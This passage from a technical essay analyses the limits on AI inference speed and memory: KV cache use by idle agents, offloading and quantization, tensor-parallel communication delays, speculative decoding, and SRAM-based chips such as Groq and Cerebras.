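While an agent waits for a tool to finish, such as a set of software tests, it generates nothing, but its cache stays in the chip's memory unless the serving software removes it. The median gap between requests in AgentX was 3.84 seconds. On a full GB200 rack, an agent would need about ten seconds to produce its 444 tokens, so it would spend roughly a quarter of its time waiting. At 578 tokens per second, it would produce them in 0.8 seconds and wait more than 80 percent of the time. Faster agents leave their caches idle for a larger share of the time unless the tools become faster too.

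Most tool calls are short, but a few long ones account for most of the time an agent spends waiting for tools. According to *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026), half of the tool calls in the coding traces behind *Idleness is Relative* (2026) finished within 1.1 seconds and 90 percent within about two seconds. Zhu and colleagues found that the 4 percent of tool calls that took longer than a minute made up 85 percent of the total tool time. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four public collections of agent sessions and attributes the long calls to installations, builds and test suites.

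People cause even longer pauses. In Microsoft's research agent, the model was working for only 5.6 percent of the time between a session's first and last call. Pauses between an answer and the user's next message made up 7 percent of the gaps but 93 percent of the idle time. Without these pauses, I roughly estimate that the model would be working about half of the time. An operator running autonomous agents would therefore waste much less memory on idle caches than today's services for human users do, though still a good deal.

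Arya and colleagues estimate that keeping the caches of all 11,358 research sessions open at the busiest moment would take 502 TB. They assume the cache format of Llama 2 70B because Microsoft does not disclose its models' designs. With a cache as compact as Kimi K2.6's, the same sessions would need about 54 TB, slightly more than the free memory of four GB200 racks.

Agents also use memory outside the AI chips. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten agent applications and found that the isolated environment where an agent runs programs could use up to 28 GB of ordinary server memory per session. In their production data, sessions often sat idle for minutes or hours while keeping their files, tools and conversation history.

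The operator can keep an idle cache where it is, move it to slower memory, or delete it and process the text again later. *TripleKV* (2026) compares serving systems that differ in this choice. Continuum keeps the cache on the chip throughout the tool call, so the agent can resume at once but other agents cannot use the space. vLLM moves the cache out when another agent needs room, and the first agent has to wait for it to load again. TokenCake tries to predict when the tool will finish and loads the cache shortly before then, which removes the wait but reserves memory that another agent could have used.

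Deleting caches after a long pause adds little recomputation. Arya and colleagues replayed Microsoft's records with different limits on how long a cache could sit idle. Deleting every cache that had been idle for an hour cut the peak memory for research sessions from 502 to 141 TB, and the share of calls that had to process their whole context again rose only from 4.1 to 4.5 percent. A limit of 15 minutes brought the peak down to 97 TB and the share up to 5.2 percent. With a limit of one minute, the share reached 14 percent, because the software was deleting caches during ordinary tool calls.

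Offloading a cache to the server's main memory and loading it back is usually much quicker than rebuilding it. Quilici and colleagues describe a test of AMD's serving software in which loading the cache for 32,000 tokens from main memory took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. When DeepSeek V4's caches no longer fit on the chips, vLLM's developers measured 82 percent more output and 47 percent lower average delay with offloading than with recomputation.

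AgentX shows that the need for offloading depends on how much memory the chips have. A server with B300 chips had room for about 43 million tokens of DeepSeek V4 cache. While serving 384 sessions, it read 91 percent of the input from the chips' own memory. A server with B200 chips had room for 22 million tokens. It served only 196 sessions, but read 73 percent of the input from the chips' memory and nearly 20 percent from main memory. The B300 has 50 percent more memory than the B200 but room for twice as much cache, presumably because the weights take up the same space on both.

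Offloading lets an operator keep more agents open, but it barely increases the number that can generate at the same time. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) explains that ordinary attention needs every token's keys and values on the chip while an agent generates. The connection to main memory is too slow to replace the chip's own memory. Singh puts the speed of a common type of connection at 64 GB/s, about one-fiftieth of an H100's memory bandwidth. Reading a 5 GB cache through it for every token would limit one agent to 13 tokens per second and leave no bandwidth for a second.

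### Making room for more copies

Agents that begin with the same text can share its cache. Suppose an operator gives every agent on the GB200 rack the same 100,000-token briefing, and each agent adds 42,000 tokens of its own. The rack stores the briefing once, in 3.5 GB, and each agent needs only another 1.5 GB. About 8,800 agents would fit instead of 2,600, with no loss of quality. Sharing saves space but does not by itself reduce reading. If each agent still reads the briefing separately for every token, each one slows to 13 tokens per second and the rack's total output hardly changes. Only software that reads the shared part once for all the agents can raise the total.

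Quantizing the cache, which means storing each number in fewer bits, saves both space and reading time. With half a byte per number instead of one, Kimi K2.6's cache for 142,000 tokens would shrink to 2.5 GB. The rack could then hold about 5,200 agents, each still running at 43 tokens per second, and its total output would double.

Shrinking the cache raises throughput less when the weights still account for much of the data read from memory. *MLAfication* (2026) cut the cache of Qwen2.5-7B from 16 to 8 bits and measured throughput gains of 9 to 50 percent, depending on the workload, and up to 60 percent on a second model. Converting Qwen2.5-7B to latent attention, with the cache still at 16 bits, raised throughput by 3 to 55 percent.

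Storing the cache at 4 bits appears to reduce quality only slightly in standard tests. Arya and colleagues collected published results for Llama models. In models that already used lower precision for their other numbers, a 4-bit cache raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.12 to 0.14. In models with both 4-bit weights and a 4-bit cache, average accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. These tests used single requests, so they do not show whether small errors build up over hundreds of steps. A cache that latent attention has already compressed may also tolerate less rounding. Below 4 bits, according to Singh, simple methods lose quality quickly, though more elaborate ones have reached 3 bits with little loss.

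A system can also compress idle caches instead of deleting them. Arya and colleagues replayed the busiest hour of research traffic with a tenth of the memory that its caches needed. When the software deleted the caches that had been idle longest, 63 percent of calls had to process their whole context again. Even with advance knowledge of when each session would resume, the share was 31 percent. Keeping 4-bit copies of the idle caches in the same memory reduced it to 14 percent. Moving those copies to main memory reduced it to 9 percent, or to less than 6 percent with twice as much main memory. The simulation did not include the time needed to compress or move the caches, so a real system would gain less.

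Some methods delete the tokens that seem least important. Singh reports that one such method, SnapKV, keeps about a quarter of the tokens and nearly matches the full cache on common long-text tests. But the software cannot recover a deleted token, and accuracy can drop abruptly when a task depends on a deleted detail. A coding agent may need one line from a file it read an hour earlier, so deleting tokens is a risky way to fit more agents in memory.

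Sparse attention avoids that risk by keeping all the tokens and reading only some of them. For each new token, a small component selects the earlier tokens that matter most. This cuts the reading, but LMSYS's *HiSparse* (2026) points out that the whole cache normally still has to be in the chip's memory. The rule of bandwidth divided by capacity then no longer holds. If a model with Kimi K2.6's cache read only a tenth of it per step, the rack would still hold 2,600 agents, but each agent's reading limit would rise from 43 to about 320 tokens per second.

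HiSparse, a technique for models with sparse attention, moves most of the cache to main memory and keeps a smaller part on the chip. The chip no longer has to hold an agent's whole context while the agent is generating, so more agents can run at once. Quilici and colleagues caution that the version they examined helps with capacity for long contexts but does not yet increase throughput when many agents are running.

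Hybrid models replace attention in some of their layers with a summary of fixed size, which the model updates with each token. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 both work this way. *KV-LTM* gives the memory that a model like this needs as

total cache = sessions × size of the summary + tokens × bytes per token in the remaining layers

Only the second part grows with the context, so the memory saving is largest for the longest-running agents. But a summary makes prefix reuse harder. With an ordinary cache, the software can return to any earlier point in the text by ignoring the later tokens. A summary mixes together everything up to the latest token, so returning to an earlier point requires either a version stored at that point or reprocessing the text from an older version. In AMD's software, storing a version after every request reduced throughput by 17.5 percent on traffic that never reused text. Storing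 versions at wider intervals avoided most of that loss.

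## What stops a single copy from running faster?

Even when a copy has a chip to itself, its speed is limited because the chip has to read the weights for every token. Spreading the weights over more chips shortens this step, since each chip has less to read. One H100 takes 21 milliseconds to read the 70-billion-weight model. Eight H100s would each read an eighth of it in 2.6 milliseconds, so a copy could run at about 380 tokens per second instead of 48. Real systems fall well short of this, mainly because the chips have to exchange results many times for every token.

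### Splitting a matrix across chips

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different set of layers. A token must pass through the layers in order, so only one chip at a time works for any given copy, and the copy runs no faster. Tensor parallelism gives every chip a piece of every matrix, so all the chips read their pieces at the same time. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) compared the two methods on a pair of linked desktop machines. With one copy running, pipeline parallelism left the time per token within 3 percent of a single machine's, while tensor parallelism cut it to between 52 and 73 percent of the single machine's time.

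With tensor parallelism, each chip computes only part of the answer. Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix produces a new list, and each number in it is a sum with one term for every number in the old list. If one chip holds the half of the matrix that applies to the first half of the old list, and a second chip holds the rest, each can compute only its own share of every sum. Before the model can continue, the chips must perform an all-reduce, an exchange that adds up their partial sums and gives every chip the total.

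*SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes two all-reduces in every layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block, which holds most of the layer's weights. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 160 exchanges per token, and each has to finish before the next can start. For a single copy, an exchange typically involves only 4 to 8 kilobytes, but it still took 5.1 microseconds on eight H200s, a version of the H100 with faster memory. The chips spent more than 3 of those microseconds checking that the others were ready.

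These delays matter little if the chips take a long time to read the model's weights. The desktop machines have slow memory, and dense models ran nearly twice as fast on two of them as on one. Mixture-of-experts models gained less because they read fewer weights per token. The H200's memory is much faster, so the exchanges take up a larger share of the time. When Taneja and colleagues spread Llama 3.1 8B over eight H200s instead of one, it ran less than twice as fast. The time per token fell from 2.73 to 1.43 milliseconds, and the exchanges accounted for 30 percent of the remaining time.

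### Steinhardt's scaling argument

In 2022, it seemed possible that a single copy could run much faster if a developer was willing to waste hardware. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, Steinhardt (2022) estimated how fast a large cluster could produce a single token, to find out how quickly AI systems might do research.

When a batch of b copies passes through a matrix with d rows and d columns, the amount of arithmetic grows with b × d × d. The chips also have to move the weights (d × d) and the inputs and outputs (b × d each), and the size of each of these tables depends on only two dimensions. Cutting all three dimensions in half splits the multiplication into eight blocks, which can each go to a different chip. Each chip then does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data.

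If moving data is the slow part, each chip finishes in a quarter of the time. As Erdil summarizes the argument, eight times as many chips should give four times the speed at half the utilization. Repeating the step would give 16 times the speed with 64 times the chips, at a quarter of the utilization.

Steinhardt estimated that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model from DeepMind, would take about 0.7 milliseconds per token on a cluster of A100s, the chip that preceded the H100. That is roughly 1,400 tokens per second, with utilization still reasonably high. By the same rule, cutting utilization to a tenth would make the model a hundred times faster.

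Steinhardt acknowledged that memory and network delays would eventually stop a single copy from getting faster, but left them out of the scaling rule. They matter even at the speeds in the post. Chinchilla needs 160 matrix multiplications in a row, and Steinhardt put the delay for each at around 1.5 microseconds. These delays add up to 0.24 milliseconds per token, so the model could not exceed about 4,200 tokens per second, only three times the original estimate.

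### The best number of chips

Erdil asks why companies do not serve models at much higher speeds if the scaling argument is right. Each exchange of data between chips takes longer as more chips take part, so beyond a certain number, adding chips slows the copy down.

Suppose the chips taking part in an exchange form a ring, and each can pass data only to its neighbour. With R chips, adding up the partial sums takes R − 1 hops, and distributing the total takes another R − 1. Erdil assumes about 1 microsecond per hop, based on NVIDIA's lowest-delay communication method.

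In a large group of chips, it is most efficient to cut each matrix along both its rows and its columns, which arranges the chips in a square grid. Each chip then exchanges results only with the others in its own row or column. An exchange involves about √n of the n chips, so in a group of 64 it needs 14 hops instead of 126. But a standard layer now needs four exchanges instead of two, one for each matrix multiplication that has to wait for the one before.

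Let L be the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer and h the time per hop. As before, N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight and B the bandwidth of one chip. For short texts and batches up to the critical size,

time per token = 2Lrh(√n − 1) + pN/(nB)

The first term is communication, which grows with the square root of the number of chips. The second is reading, which falls in proportion to the number of chips. The table shows both for Llama 3 70B on H100s, with 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and two bytes per weight. (The weights would not fit on one H100, so the first row is hypothetical.)

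| Chips | Reading | Communication | Time per token | Serial speed (tokens/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42.7 ms | 0 ms | 42.7 ms | 23 |
| 4 | 10.7 ms | 0.6 ms | 11.3 ms | 88 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 |
| 16 | 2.7 ms | 1.9 ms | 4.6 ms | 218 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 234 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 5.1 ms | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 ms | 9.6 ms | 9.8 ms | 102 |

The copy runs fastest on 26 chips, but most of the speedup is reached by 16. Going from 16 chips to 26 makes the copy only 7 percent faster and requires more than 60 percent more hardware.

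To find the optimum in general, differentiate the time per token with respect to n and set the result to zero:

Lrh/√n = pN/(n²B)

Solving for n gives the best number of chips:

n* = (pN/(LrhB))^(2/3)

Putting n* back into the formula gives the shortest possible time:

minimum time = 3(Lrh)^(2/3) × (pN/B)^(1/3) − 2Lrh

For large models, the last term is small enough to ignore in a rough estimate.

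A single copy's speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth, so doubling bandwidth makes it about 26 percent faster, provided the operator also adjusts the number of chips. Halving the time per hop makes it about 59 percent faster. Rubin has 5.7 times the bandwidth of an H100, so a single copy on one chip would run 5.7 times as fast. But if the time per hop stayed the same, the full formula would give Llama 3 70B a top speed of about 480 tokens per second on eight Rubin chips, only twice the H100 figure.

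The number of layers matters more than their width. Doubling the number of layers doubles the minimum time, because it doubles both the reading and the number of exchanges. Doubling the width of every layer quadruples the number of weights but raises the minimum time by only about 59 percent. Developers usually increase both as they build larger models. Erdil assumes that the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of weights, as it roughly did in the models DeepMind trained for its Chinchilla research. The minimum time then grows with

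N^(1/4 × 2/3) × N^(1/3) = N^(1/2)

A model with 100 times as many weights would therefore run at about a tenth of the speed, if each model ran on its best number of chips.

### Comparing the formula with measured speeds

Erdil's 2025 predictions of the maximum speed on H100s range from 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, using 11 chips, to 56 for GPT-4, using 173 chips. The GPT-4 prediction is based on an unofficial description of the model's design. In Erdil's 2024 data, the fastest commercial services on NVIDIA chips reached about 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and 150 for Llama 3 70B. These speeds were within about a factor of two of the predicted limits, and far below Steinhardt's estimate for a model of Chinchilla's size.

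The square-root rule also fits older measurements from Google. In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) timed three sizes of Google's PaLM model on its TPU v4 chips. Erdil takes the best times per token from their chart as 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for the models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Starting from the smallest model, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. The predictions are close, but the evidence covers only three models from one family. Pope and colleagues had already noticed the approximate square-root pattern, which Erdil then derived from the hardware.

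The PaLM measurements also show that reading the weights took up little of the time. With one byte per weight, the 540-billion-weight model took 28.5 milliseconds per token on 64 chips. Reading the weights at the chips' rated bandwidth would have taken about 7 milliseconds. With two bytes per weight, the chips had to read twice as much weight data, but the time per token rose by only 29 percent, to 36.9 milliseconds.

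PaLM's design already reduced communication. In a standard layer, the feed-forward block waits for the result of attention. PaLM computes both from the same input, which removes one of the two exchanges in each layer. When Pope and colleagues restored the standard order, each step took 14 percent longer with a batch of 512. The effect could be larger with only a few copies. In Erdil's formula, halving the exchanges per layer would raise the limit for Llama 3 70B from 234 to about 360 tokens per second.

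Several simplifications make these limits too high. The formula leaves out the KV cache, which is large for a coding agent, and assumes that an exchange has no startup delay. Erdil's more detailed model adds 6.8 microseconds for starting each exchange and about 4 microseconds for launching each matrix multiplication. It gives Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights a maximum of 152 tokens per second on 24 H100s. The simple formula would give about 307 with weights of that size.

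One omitted effect could instead make a copy faster. While the chips wait for an exchange, they could load some of the next layer's weights into their on-chip caches. Erdil points out that about 35 GPUs together have enough cache for a whole layer of a 70-billion-weight model, so a large group could load weights during much of its communication time.

### How quickly can chips exchange results?

Adding chips can slow a copy down, especially in a large batch. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) compared groups of two and eight chips. Using eight chips instead of two cut the time per token from 15.4 to 9.6 milliseconds when one copy was running, but raised it from 24.4 to 30.9 milliseconds when 128 were.

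A larger batch can slow each exchange between chips because every copy adds its own numbers to it. According to *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026), fixed startup delays account for most of the communication time in small batches, while the bandwidth of the connections between chips is the limit in large ones. Erdil estimates that a batch of 100 copies can add 16 microseconds to every exchange on a server with eight H100s.

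Delays also jump when a group of chips extends beyond one server. *Decode Token Parallelism* (2026) ran Llama 3.1 405B on H100s with a batch of 128. An exchange among 64 chips took 6.5 times as long as one among eight, while Erdil's square-root formula gives 3.8 times. With 64 chips, each had an eighth as much computing to do, yet the feed-forward block took 55 percent longer. A GB200 rack avoids the slower network between servers because fast connections link all its chips.

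With faster exchanges, an operator could run one copy on many more chips. Davies and colleagues calculate that a single copy of Llama 3 70B could reach at most 486 tokens per second on eight chips, about 1,200 on 32, and 2,100 on 128. In Erdil's formula, speed falls beyond 26 chips. The results differ mainly because of the delay assumed for each exchange. Davies and colleagues assume 0.2 microseconds for small groups and 1.5 for any group of more than 16 chips, while Erdil's formula gives 8 microseconds for 26 chips and 21 for 128. Erdil notes, however, that very large groups would use a tree-shaped pattern instead of the ring, and that its delay grows more slowly.

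Even with the shorter delay, 128 chips spend about three quarters of the time per token on exchanges. Davies and colleagues conclude that much of the extra memory bandwidth is wasted unless the delay is around 1 microsecond.

The delays measured on eight H200s lie between these assumptions. Standard software took 5.1 microseconds per exchange. Taneja and colleagues reduced this to 2.4 microseconds by having the network switch add up the partial sums and letting chips fetch results before confirming that all the others were ready. If a result was incomplete, the software fetched it again. The new method took almost the same time with two, four and eight chips, so the delay does not have to grow with the number of chips, at least within one server.

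If the delay stayed at 2.4 microseconds in larger groups, adding chips would always make a copy faster, but by less and less. An 80-layer model with two exchanges per layer would still spend 0.39 milliseconds per token on those exchanges, which would limit a copy to about 2,600 tokens per second however many chips it had. Engineers are still trying to lower the delay on newer hardware. *flash-comm* (2026), for example, tests a faster method on eight B300s. Drafting several tokens at once leaves the delay unchanged but takes fewer passes to produce the same output.

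### Fixed delays within a chip

Each chip ran the model alone, so communication between chips cannot explain the gap that Chen found between the L4 and the H100. The full study covered four NVIDIA chips and contexts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B with the shortest context. The minimum time is the time the chip would need to read the weights and cache at its rated bandwidth.

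| Chip | Bandwidth | Minimum time per token | Measured time per token | Share of rated bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L4 | 0.30 TB/s | 51.2 ms | 63.2 ms | 81% |
| L40S | 0.86 TB/s | 17.8 ms | 24.6 ms | 72% |
| A100 | 2.04 TB/s | 7.5 ms | 24.2 ms | 31% |
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 4.6 ms | 17.0 ms | 27% |

The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4 but ran the model less than four times as fast. The A100 has more than twice the bandwidth of the L40S but was barely faster.

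The launch delay described earlier causes part of the shortfall. This model needs about 280 separate operations per token, and the server's ordinary processor has to launch each one. Chen removed most of the delay with CUDA Graphs, a feature that records the whole sequence of operations once and replays it. In ten new runs on the H100, the average time fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, while on the L4 it fell only from 64.5 to 62.5.

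Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to launch overhead, but the experiment only partly supports this, because the H100 was still about 7 milliseconds above its minimum with CUDA Graphs. Taneja and colleagues came closer to the bandwidth limit with a program that combines the entire pass into one operation and loads the next weights in advance. It took 2.73 milliseconds per token for Llama 3.1 8B on one H200, which works out to roughly 60 percent of the rated bandwidth. The 27 percent in Chen's study therefore reflects the standard PyTorch software as well as the chip.

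Software also determines whether compressing the weights helps. Chen tested three packages that store Qwen2.5-7B at about 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which should make the model nearly four times as fast on the L4. The time per token fell from 62 milliseconds to 59 with one package, 45 with another and 17 with the third, which has routines written for that type of chip.

Chen did not test models above 8 billion weights. On a single chip, a larger model takes longer to read, so fixed delays matter less. Spreading the model over many chips makes each chip's share small again, so the delays matter more. With a 70-billion-weight model on eight chips, at one byte per weight, each chip reads about 9 gigabytes, compared with 15 in Chen's test, and has more layers to get through. In the eight-chip test of Llama 3.1 8B, perfect scaling would have brought the time per token down to 0.34 milliseconds,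 but the exchanges between chips added about 0.43, and other delays that did not shrink with the number of chips added another 0.66.

Bandwidth is therefore a good guide to serial speed when each chip has a lot to read, as on a rack full of long-running agents, but not when an operator tries to run a few copies as fast as possible. The earlier calculation for a GB200 rack counted only the time spent reading, and gave 43 tokens per second for each of 2,600 agents and 578 for each of 100. Suppose the model has 61 layers, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and each layer needs two exchanges of 5.1 microseconds each, which adds 0.6 milliseconds to every step. The 2,600 agents would slow only to about 42 tokens per second, but the 100 fast ones would drop to about 425, before counting delays within the chips.

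## How do drafting methods and specialized chips raise the speed limit?

Drafting methods speed up a copy by producing several tokens in one pass through the model. Some new chips shorten the pass, mostly by keeping the weights in much faster memory.

### How speculative decoding works

A chip can check a guess at the next few tokens much faster than it can produce them one by one, because it can run them all through the model together, as in prefill, and read the weights only once.

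In speculative decoding, a small draft model writes several tokens one after another. The large model then processes the whole draft in a single pass, which gives its own probabilities for every position. The software compares the two models' probabilities to decide how much of the draft to keep.

In the version that Epoch AI describes, the software keeps a drafted token if it matches the large model's prediction. But services often pick tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, which requires a probabilistic rule. Let p be the large model's probability for a drafted token and q the draft model's. The software checks the tokens in order and accepts each with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it, because the later tokens were drafted to follow the rejected one. It then draws a replacement, choosing each token in proportion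 to the amount by which p exceeds q. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one more token, using probabilities that the large model already produced in the same pass.

Suppose the large model gives "red" a probability of 60 percent, "blue" 30 percent and "green" 10 percent, while the draft model gives them 40, 50 and 10 percent. The draft model proposes "red" 40 percent of the time and "green" 10 percent of the time, and the software always accepts both. It proposes "blue" half of the time, and the software accepts three fifths of those proposals (0.3 ÷ 0.5), so "blue" appears 30 percent of the time. In the remaining 20 percent of cases, the software rejects "blue" and replaces it with "red", because "red" is the only word with a higher probability under the large model than under the draft model. This brings the total for "red" to 60 percent, so all three words appear exactly as often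 as they would under the large model.

The same holds for any two sets of probabilities. A token enters the text as an accepted draft with probability q × min(1, p/q), which equals the smaller of p and q. It enters as a replacement with probability p − q if p is larger than q, and never otherwise. These two probabilities add up to p in every case. A bad draft model therefore wastes time but does not make the text worse.

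### How many tokens does a pass yield?

Assume that the software accepts each drafted token with the same probability a, whatever happened to the others, and that a draft has k tokens. The second drafted token counts only if the first one did, which has probability a², and so on:

expected tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

The 1 is the token that every pass adds, however many drafted tokens are accepted. It either replaces the first rejected token or follows a fully accepted draft.

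| Acceptance rate | 2 drafted tokens | 4 drafted tokens | 8 drafted tokens | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.96 | 2.31 | 2.47 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.44 | 3.36 | 4.33 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 4.10 | 6.13 | 10 |

At a 60 percent acceptance rate, drafting more than four tokens at a time gains almost nothing. In practice, the rate varies with the text, because a small model can often guess the end of a common phrase or a line of routine code but not the next step of a difficult argument.

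With one copy of the 70-billion-weight model running on an H100, each pass takes 20.9 milliseconds, so the copy produces about 48 tokens per second. A draft model with a billion one-byte weights needs 0.3 milliseconds per token, or 1.2 milliseconds for a draft of four. Drafting and one pass of the large model together take 22.1 milliseconds and, at 80 percent acceptance, yield an average of 3.36 tokens. This raises the copy's speed to about 152 tokens per second.

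Drafting also spreads the fixed delays of a pass over more tokens. When Epoch AI fitted its model to benchmark results for Kimi K2.5, it found about 5 milliseconds of delay per pass that did not depend on batch size. Communication, scheduling operations and uneven loads on the experts all contribute. That delay alone would limit a copy to 200 tokens per second at one token per pass, or about 670 at 3.36 tokens per pass.

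### Why large batches gain less

Checking a draft adds little memory reading, but it does add arithmetic. With four drafted tokens, each copy sends five tokens through the model, so the H100 reaches its critical batch size at 59 copies instead of 295. Up to that point, ignoring the draft model's own time, each copy runs at about 160 tokens per second. With 300 copies, a pass takes 106 milliseconds and drafting slows each copy from 47 to 32 tokens per second, because the chip computes five tokens per copy and keeps an average of only 3.36. An operator with that many short requests would do better without drafting. For short texts, drafting makes each copy faster when there are few copies, but it doesn't raise the chip's maximum output.

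Drafting helps more when agents have long contexts. Reading their caches leaves the arithmetic units partly idle even when memory is full, and one read of a copy's cache can serve all of its drafted tokens. On the GB200 rack with 2,600 coding agents, each step took 23 milliseconds of reading and roughly 9 of arithmetic. Drafting two tokens per step would raise the arithmetic to 27 milliseconds. At 80 percent acceptance, each agent would then produce about 90 tokens per second instead of 43, and the rack could still run all 2,600.

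The gain could be even larger on hardware that falls short of its ratings. At the efficiencies Epoch AI found, reading would take about 78 milliseconds and arithmetic 14, which leaves time to check four drafted tokens. An agent on a full rack would then generate about 43 tokens per second, up from the 13 calculated earlier. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the 78 milliseconds include communication between chips, and checking more tokens means sending more data.

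Drafting saves little reading time for a single copy of a sparse model. The model routes each drafted token to its own experts. If these choices are independent, a pass of DeepSeek-V3 with five tokens reads 113 GB of weights instead of 37, which is three times the reading for 3.36 times the tokens. Neighbouring tokens may share experts more often than chance, and the copy still saves on fixed delays, but it does not get the dense model's threefold gain. In a batch of several hundred copies, the chips read nearly all the experts anyway, so drafted tokens add almost no reading. Drafting therefore suits sparse models best at medium batch sizes, below the roughly 1,100 copies at which five tokens each would use up the arithmetic capacity of H100s.

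Epoch AI estimates that the best drafting implementations triple decode throughput at a fixed batch size, but increase total throughput only 1.6 to 2 times because drafting doesn't speed up prefill. Those totals would follow if decode took 56 to 75 percent of the time before drafting.

Drafting also competes for idle arithmetic with chunked prefill, in which the chips process the input of new requests piece by piece during other copies' decode steps. In Epoch AI's model, a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 with inputs of 8,000 tokens has no idle arithmetic left at about 870 copies, even without drafting. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, it runs out at about 130 copies. These figures assume that the rack processes every input from the start, so agents that reuse most of their context would leave more arithmetic for drafting.

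### Multi-token prediction and diffusion

A developer can also build the drafting into the model. In multi-token prediction, a small extra module, trained along with the main model, uses the main model's internal results to guess a further token. The main model checks this guess like any other draft. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that the model accepts 80 to 90 percent of these guesses and generates text 1.8 times as fast. The formula gives 1.8 to 1.9 for a single drafted token at those rates. This method affects the trade-off in the same way as a separate draft model, but the operator does not have to find and run one.

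Diffusion language models start with a block of blank positions and fill them in over several passes, working on many positions at once instead of from left to right. If a model fills 64 positions in 16 passes, it averages four tokens per pass. But each pass processes the whole block, so the arithmetic per token is 16 times that of ordinary decode. With only a few copies running, the chip has idle arithmetic capacity to use for this, but with a large batch the extra work would reduce total output. Diffusion therefore mainly extends the fast end of the trade-off. Using fewer passes makes the model faster but tends to make the text worse, and no acceptance rule guarantees that the text matches what a conventional model would have written.

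In May 2025, Google reported a speed of 1,479 tokens per second for its experimental Gemini Diffusion, not counting startup time. In February 2026, the start-up Inception claimed about 1,000 tokens per second for its Mercury 2 on Blackwell chips. Both figures come from the companies themselves.

### Chips that hold the weights in SRAM

A chip that reads its weights from SRAM instead of HBM spends almost no time waiting for them, but it has room for only a small part of a large model. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, a rack that came out of a $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq in December 2025, has 256 chips with about 500 megabytes of SRAM each and no HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Cerebras makes a single chip out of most of a silicon wafer. The table uses the companies' specifications to compare these two systems with racks that use HBM. The specifications for the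 Trainium3 server, which contains Amazon's own AI chips, come from AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). The last column is bandwidth divided by capacity, which for HBM systems gave the speed of each copy when the memory is full.

| System | Memory | Bandwidth | Full reads of the memory per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB200 rack | 13.4 TB of HBM | 576 TB/s | 43 |
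| Trainium3 server | 20.7 TB of HBM | 706 TB/s | 34 |
| Groq 3 LPX rack | 0.128 TB of SRAM | 40,000 TB/s | about 310,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (one wafer) | 0.044 TB of SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | about 480,000 |

The LPX rack has 69 times the bandwidth of the GB200 rack and about a hundredth of the memory. No copy will run at close to 310,000 tokens per second, because other delays limit it to a far lower speed.

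Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services, measured 3,431 tokens per second on the Groq hardware in a reasoning task with 100,000 tokens of context. The hardware was running Gemma 4 31B, a dense Google model with 31 billion weights. The fastest public service reached 870 tokens per second. The comparison favours NVIDIA because its private test service handled one request at a time, while the public services shared their hardware among many customers. NVIDIA showed 10,996 tokens per second for the same model on stage and labelled that figure as self-reported.

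At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes 291 microseconds. Reading 31 GB at the rack's full bandwidth would take less than one microsecond, but the whole rack cannot work on every layer at once. Tom's Hardware calculates that storing the weights at one byte each takes about 62 chips. If those chips worked strictly one after another, each would need 3.2 microseconds to read its own memory, for a total of about 200 microseconds per token. Passing results between chips, at 350 nanoseconds per transfer, would add about 20 microseconds. To reach NVIDIA's higher figure, several chips would have to work on the same token at once, or each pass would have to produce more than one token.

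The Groq design also reduces coordination delays. Its compiler, the software that translates the model into instructions for the chip, schedules in advance what happens in every clock cycle. Because the schedule sets when data will arrive, the chips can in principle skip much of the checking that took up more than half of each exchange on the eight H200s.

This speed comes with much less memory per rack. After loading Gemma, a full LPX rack has 97 GB left. Even with a cache as compact as Kimi K2.6's, that is enough for only 19 coding agents with 142,000 tokens of context each. Kimi K2.6 has 500 GB of weights, so four racks would hold the model and just two agents. Five racks, with 1,280 chips, would hold 28. It would take 105 LPX racks to match the memory of the one GB200 rack that holds 2,600 of these agents. Tom's Hardware notes that NVIDIA's presentation did not address models of this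 size, for which capacity becomes the main constraint. Used alone, SRAM chips therefore allow faster copies but are very poorly suited to running many copies with long contexts.

Cerebras faces the same limit with a larger chip. Each wafer-sized chip holds as much data as 88 Groq chips, and data can cross it without leaving the chip, which avoids many of the slower exchanges between separate processors. In May 2025, Artificial Analysis measured 2,522 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware for Llama 4 Maverick, a sparse model with 400 billion weights, of which 17 billion are active for each token. Storing all 400 billion weights would take 10 wafers at one byte per weight, or 19 at two bytes. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 1,000 tokens per second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model with a context window of 128,000 tokens that runs on Cerebras chips, but it has not published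 the model's size.

### Dividing the work between different chips

An operator who runs prefill and decode on separate machines can also use a different kind of chip for each.
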